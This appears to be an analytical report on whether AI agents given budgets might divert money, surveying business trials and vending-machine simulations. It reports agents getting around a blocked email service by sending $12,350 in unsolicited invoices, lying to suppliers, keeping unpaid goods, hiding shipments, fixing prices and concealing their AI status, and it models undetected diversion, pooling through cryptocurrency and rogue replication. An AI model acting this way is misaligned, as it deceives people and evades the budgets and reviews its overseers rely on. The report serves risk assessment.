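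The agent had trouble paying for the testers. It used the bank's API to create a virtual card locked to the testing company, but a fault at the bank kept it from getting the security code. It then tried its other virtual card, but its login had expired. When a bank transfer through Stripe also failed, it emailed the testing company for transfer instructions. The final balance was $99.50 lower, so one of the payment attempts evidently worked. The merchant lock didn't restrict the agent, because the agent had chosen the merchant. A company that freezes an agent's card should check whether the agent has other ways to pay.

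*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes AI agents that were told to make as much money as possible. One agent, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, offered paid reviews of public software projects. When its email provider limited its messages, it bought a subscription to another email service and sent 113 more before that service blocked it too. It then sent 50 Stripe invoices, totaling $12,350, to people who hadn't ordered anything. In its reasoning, the agent called Stripe a "legitimate workaround for delivery", since Stripe emails each invoice itself.

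The invoices totaled 41 times the agent's $300 budget, but a spending limit doesn't restrict how much money an agent can request from other people. If a stranger had paid, the company would have had to refund the money and might have faced a fraud complaint. Bottleneck halted the agent and voided the invoices after recipients complained about spam. If an agent quietly bought computing time for itself, there would be no spam recipients to report it.

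Other agents withheld or made up information when it helped with their work. Luna chose not to tell some job applicants that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. It did tell an applicant who asked why its camera was off. In MMM-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one. An agent willing to enter a false birth date could more easily open accounts for itself, since a sign-up form that asks only for a birth date relies on the applicant to tell the truth.

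MMM-Bench banned unsolicited sales messages, and Faisal doesn't report any spam from its agents. The rule may have helped, but MMM-Bench also used newer models, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Simulations let researchers repeat a trial many times at low cost. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced a simulated vending machine business, partly to test whether models could acquire capital. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model failed in some runs, for example by misreading a delivery schedule and never recovering.

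Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, is harder. Each model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to run one vending machine. The model searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices, while paying $2 a day for the location. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

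The table combines final balances with the conduct described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (late September 2026). Some of the conduct occurred in Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version in which several models run vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
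| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing |

Scores in the vending machine simulation have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports earlier results of $3,591 for ChatGPT 5.2 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. But profit in the simulation doesn't carry over directly to real businesses, since all 15 in MMM-Bench lost money.

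Models often misremember prices, so Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the resulting figures were roughly what its previous distributor had charged.

GPT-6 Sol's unpaid goods matter more for a budget, because when a supplier forgets to charge for goods it ships, the agent gains something of value and no charge appears on the card statement. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, so it would presumably have kept hiding them whenever it got the chance.

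Several models also tried to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon's other business simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors but soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

The instructions probably encouraged some of this. The system prompt tells the model that its bank balance will be the only measure of its performance. But GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, so dishonesty wasn't necessary to do well.

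### Has an agent taken money for itself?

None of these trials has produced a clear case of diversion. Grok 4.5 paid itself $5 in Bottleneck's trial, but apparently as a customer of its own business, which would have made its revenue look better without leaving the agent anything to keep. In the simulations, the money from lies and unpaid goods went into the account that the model had been told to fill.

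The paid testers are harder to classify. Bottleneck wanted the app to grow, and the agent spent almost $100 making it look as though it had. This is diversion in a broad sense, because the money went to something the principal didn't want. But the agent was still trying to raise a number it had been asked to raise, and it gained no resources it could use later.

The closest known case of an agent taking resources is ROME, the Alibaba model that mined cryptocurrency on its training servers. ROME had no budget, and it is unclear why it mined cryptocurrency.

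Agents might have left the money alone because they weren't inclined to take it or because they couldn't have used it. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tested the second possibility with tasks covering the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running without permission, including obtaining money and computing power. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The models could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled with identity checks. Models have improved greatly since then, so those difficulties may not protect a budget today.

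### What a clean record can rule out

Small trials usually reveal common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a model lies to suppliers in half of its runs, the chance that six runs would all be honest is less than 2%. But if an agent has a probability *p* of diverting money in each run, the chance of seeing no diversion in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% only when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a diversion, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

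No published trial with real money comes close to 300 independent runs. MMM-Bench had 15 businesses, five run by each of three models. If the businesses count as independent trials and none of them diverted money, the rate of diversion could still be as high as 18%. But a fault in a model could affect all five of its businesses. If MMM-Bench counts as only three trials, one for each model, the upper limit is 63%.

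The length of a trial matters too. If an agent has a 1% chance of diverting money in any three-day period, the chance is about 10% over a month and about 70% over a year. Researchers would need roughly 36,500 three-day trials with no diversion to show that the yearly chance is below 1%, even if the risk stayed constant.

Agents might behave differently when given more money. If an agent wanted money for its own ends and expected to manage a larger budget later, it would have little reason to take $300 while researchers recorded everything it did. In its trial of seven models, Bottleneck saved screenshots and logged every message, which helped it find misconduct but also gave the agents a reason to behave.

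Agents may also recognize that they are being tested. Vending-Bench 2 tells the model that someone will evaluate its performance. A model that believes the suppliers are simulated might lie to them more readily than it would to real people, so the simulations could exaggerate ordinary dishonesty. A misaligned model might instead avoid diverting money because it expects the testers to check for diversion.

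As with reviews of purchases, what a clean record shows depends on how many diversions the testers would catch. If they would catch half, 300 clean trials are compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Testers can learn more from each trial by giving the agent a chance to take money, such as a refund that it could send to an account of its choice. Passing up 300 such chances is stronger evidence that an agent rarely diverts money than 300 trials without them, provided the agent didn't recognize the chances as tests.

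## How much could misaligned agents divert in total?

Suppose a company gives each of 200 agents a card with a $1,000 monthly limit. Together they would divert $200,000 in a month if they spent their whole budgets on their own ends, or $6,000 if they quietly diverted 3% of their budgets. The total could be much higher than either figure because some bills aren't charged to the cards and diversion can go on for months. No one has measured the rate at which agents divert money, so any figure below without a named source is an assumption that a company should replace with its own estimate.

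### One company, one month

Suppose the company also has a cloud account that bills at the end of the month, with a quota of 500 machines at $4 an hour, and rents eight GPU machines that are idle 30% of the time. The table totals the most its agents could run up in charges or use in idle GPU time each month.

| Source | Assumptions | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Card limits | 200 agents divert $1,000 each | $200,000 |
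| Late charges above the limits | Every purchase clears at 20% over | $40,000 |
| Unpaid cloud bill | 500 machines run for 24 hours before someone stops them | $48,000 |
| Idle machines and free trials | Agents use every idle hour and open three trials | $7,600 |
| Total | | $295,600 |

The company would lose about $288,000, since the idle machines and free trials cost it nothing extra. The agents would gain less, about $256,000, because merchants would keep most of the late charges. If the cards worked only for goods that the agents had to resell at a 35% loss, the $200,000 would fall to $130,000.

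The cloud bill can grow much faster than the rest. If the machines ran for 30 days, the bill would reach $1.44 million, seven times the combined card limits. A quota of 20 machines would limit it to $57,600.

If even one agent can create cards and set their limits, card spending is capped only by the money behind the cards. With a balance of $1.5 million, the most the agents could divert by card would rise from $200,000 to $1.5 million. If the cards instead drew on a separate balance that the company tops up by $50,000 a week, the agents could divert at most about $50,000 a week.

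### How much could go unnoticed

Human cases support the 3% figure only loosely. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that people trafficked 2.0% of food benefits, and GAO estimated that 2% of federal micropurchases were improper. Neither estimate includes diversion that investigators had no way to find. The 3% also applies to what the agents actually spend, so if they need only $300 a month each, it comes to $1,800 for the whole company.

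How much agents can divert before anyone notices depends on how the company reviews purchases. If each diverted purchase costs $50, a person reviews a random 10% of purchases, and the reviewer recognizes half of the bad ones, each diverted purchase has a 5% chance of discovery. The average amount diverted up to the first catch is *v*/(*sc*), where *v* is the value of a purchase, *s* is the share reviewed and *c* is the share of bad purchases a reviewer recognizes. Here that is $1,000, or 20 purchases, which agents diverting $6,000 a month would reach in about five days. If reviewers recognized 13.6% of bad purchases instead of 50%, matching the catch rate in Anthropic's test of human reviewers, the average would be about $3,700, reached in about 18 days.

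A company that stopped all its agents after the first catch would therefore rarely lose $6,000 a month for long. But it may well treat the catch as one agent's mistake. A single agent diverting $30 a month makes only about seven bad purchases a year and has a 70% chance of not being caught that year, so most agents will seem honest if the company looks at each one separately.

If the agents buy computing time at an approved provider for their own accounts, *c* could be close to zero.

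### How long it lasts

A monthly budget limits how much agents can divert each month, so the total depends on how long they continue. If agents divert *r* dollars a month and the company takes *d* months to notice and stop them, the total is about *rd*, plus any approved charges that merchants haven't yet collected. Freezing the cards may take only minutes, so most of *d* is the time before anyone notices.

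*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect a computer intrusion. At $6,000 a month, the agents would have diverted $2,000 by then. Billing fraud by employees lasts a median of 14 months, which would bring the total to $84,000. The fraud median is probably the better guide for an agent that diverts small amounts.

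Full diversion would probably end much sooner, because the agents' work would stop. But the agents could spend all $200,000 on the first day, and another $200,000 if the limits reset before anyone noticed. Diverting 3% a month would take about 33 months to reach $200,000. A misaligned agent that expected to lose its access soon would have reason to spend everything at once, while one that expected to keep it might get more in total by taking a little each month.

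Budgets that refill only after a person's review would hold the total to $200,000 between reviews.

### When the agents share a fault

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each with a $1,000 monthly budget and a 1% chance of diverting all of it in a given month. The average loss is $2,000 a month. If the agents' faults are independent, the chance that more than ten agents divert their budgets in the same month is below 1 in 100,000. If all 200 run on one model and the fault appears in all of them or none, the average loss is still $2,000, but the company has a 1% chance each month of losing the full $200,000. Running half the agents on a different model would cut the worst likely loss to $100,000 if the two models don't share the fault, but it would also roughly double the chance of some loss.

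The same problem extends across companies. If 10,000 companies each had 200 agents running on the same model, and each agent had a $1,000 monthly card limit, the limits would add up to $2 billion a month. If the agents diverted 3% of that, they would take $60 million, although each company would lose only $6,000. With one agent per company, the total would be $300,000. No company's limit caps the total across companies, and an issuer could cap spending across all its customers' agents only on its own cards.

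Diversion on that scale would be hard to hide. With the same reviews as before, each company would catch about six of the 120 diverted purchases a month, and 10,000 companies would catch about 60,000. The model's developer could then suspend it everywhere at once, but only if companies reported what they found instead of writing off six odd purchases as mistakes. To avoid being caught even once, a model would have to divert only a handful of purchases worldwide.

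Copies of a model have already acted together against their developer's wishes. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone on a cybersecurity test coordinated through a secret message board. One agent with a shrinking computing budget used the board to pass its work to a successor with more resources. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that took part in the investigation, attributed only about 5% of the activity to a second model, so nearly all of it seems to have come from one model. These agents could find each other more easily than purchasing agents at separate companies could, because they worked on the same test in one company's systems.

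Investigating what a large group of agents did can cost more than the agents took. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the outside investigators used $400,000 of API credits in six days on site. That is twice what the 200 agents could charge to their cards in a month. Fortune (2026) estimated the computing cost of OpenAI's own review at $4 million to $15 million.

### Could agents pool the money?

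The $60 million would be much more useful pooled than split among two million agents. Many uses of computing need many chips at the same time, and $30 buys only a few hours on one chip. But agents running on the same model might make similar choices without communicating, so they could conceivably send their money to the same kind of destination.

Sending the diverted money to one account would be harder. Each agent would need to learn which account to pay, through a message or another shared signal, and the account would need an owner who could pass identity checks. A cloud provider would see one customer paying with cards from thousands of unrelated companies, which looks like card theft. A fake merchant would have a similar problem with its acquirer. Gift cards would avoid a common payee at first, but someone would still have to sell them and collect the proceeds.

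Cryptocurrency removes many of these obstacles. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that it is so easy to exchange for goods and services that obtaining it is almost the same as obtaining resources in general. A card budget is far less flexible if the issuer blocks purchases of cryptocurrency and other quasi-cash. The block therefore matters more for the total diverted across companies than for the amount diverted from one company, where an agent may be able to buy what it wants directly.

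Agents can use some diverted resources without pooling them. For example, two million agents could each spend $30 on access to an AI model and use it for their own separate work.

### What the money buys

In mid-October 2026, customers paid an average of about $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, which is probably closer to what a small buyer would pay. At that price, the same money would buy the agents 22% fewer hours. Newer chips cost much more, with the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

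*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists model access at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table shows what each sum would buy if the agents spent it all on H100s at $2.74 or all on output tokens.

| Diverted in a month | H100 time | Claude Fable 5.2 output |
|---|---|---|
| $30 (one agent, 3%) | 11 hours on one chip | 750,000 tokens |
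| $6,000 (one company, 3%) | 3 chips all month | 150 million tokens |
| $200,000 (one company, everything) | About 100 chips all month | 5 billion tokens |
| $60 million (10,000 companies, 3%) | About 30,000 chips all month | 1.5 trillion tokens |

Three chips are enough to run a modest model. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the smaller models ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $720 to $1,440 a month. A larger model needed two H100s, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour. The company's $6,000 would pay for four to eight copies of a smaller model for a month, or one copy of the larger model.

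Heavy use of a leading model costs more. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* describes 100 coding agents that used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, at a cost of $1.3 million, or about $13,000 per agent. OpenAI covered the cost as research. At that rate, $6,000 would run one agent for two weeks, and $200,000 would run 15 for a month. A slower setting would have cut the bill to about $300,000, or $3,000 per agent.

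Agents can also divert resources through these bills, without buying anything, by using tokens for their own work. If those 100 agents used 3% of their tokens this way, the diversion would come to $39,000 a month, more than six times what the 200 purchasing agents would divert by card at the same rate. A company whose agents use expensive models heavily may have more to lose through its AI bill than through its cards.

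### Rogue replication

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the abilities agents would need to do this, including earning money to fund operations, acquiring computers and copying themselves onto them. Diverted money could pay for the computers before the agents earned anything.

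Suppose one copy costs $1,000 a month to run. With $6,000 and no income, it lasts six months. If it earns $800 a month, it lasts 30 months. If it earns $1,200, it can run indefinitely, and if every copy spent its extra $200 on new copies, the population would grow by 20% a month and double in about four months. Starting money matters far less than whether each copy can cover its own costs. Agents would probably struggle to cover their costs honestly, since all 15 businesses in MMM-Bench lost money. Agents that kept diverting money wouldn't need to earn any, but only until the company noticed.

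The copies would probably run on a different model from the agent's own. A misaligned agent built on a commercial model can't run itself on rented chips unless it gets the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but that model would probably be weaker and might not share the agent's goals. If the agent bought access to its own model through the API, the developer could close the account.

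The evidence on replication has changed quickly. RepliBench, cited in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), concluded in 2025 that frontier models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but might within a few generations. By May 2026, Air and colleagues had shown open-weight models breaking into deliberately vulnerable test servers and setting up working copies of themselves. The best model succeeded in a third of the attempts it didn't refuse. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not make them highly robust. In October 2026, Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* still classed full escape as hypothetical, although AI agents had already broken out of test environments and into other organizations' systems.

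Some AI safety researchers doubt that rogue replication would lead to catastrophe unless the AI was already far more capable than people. An escaped AI would have to hide from defenders with far more computing power, and it would fall behind the leading models unless it could improve itself just as quickly. Spending large sums would also attract the attention of banks and the police. These researchers worry more about misaligned models that companies deploy on purpose, especially for AI research. Their objections are strong against an AI that tries to overtake the leading developers, but weaker against one that only needs to survive and cause trouble, because that takes much less money.

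Storing a copy takes very little money. The larger model in Air and colleagues' experiments takes up about 119 GB, which would cost about $2.40 a month to store at 2 cents per GB. One agent's $30 would cover that and a few hours of computing. A few hundred dollars could pay a freelancer for a task the agent can't do itself, such as one that requires a person to be present. A per-agent budget of $1,000 would cover all of this, and so would a budget of $100 over many months.

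Other threats need no budget, so tighter card limits do nothing against them. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus that runs its AI model on the computers it infects, so the victims pay for its computing. A rogue deployment inside an AI company would likewise use the company's chips.

Building a rival to the leading models would take far more than one company's agents could divert. If a training run cost $1 billion, the company's 200 agents would have to divert their entire budgets for more than 400 years to pay for it. At a 3% diversion rate, the agents at all 10,000 companies would need about 17 months, and their employers would have to ignore 60,000 caught purchases a month throughout.
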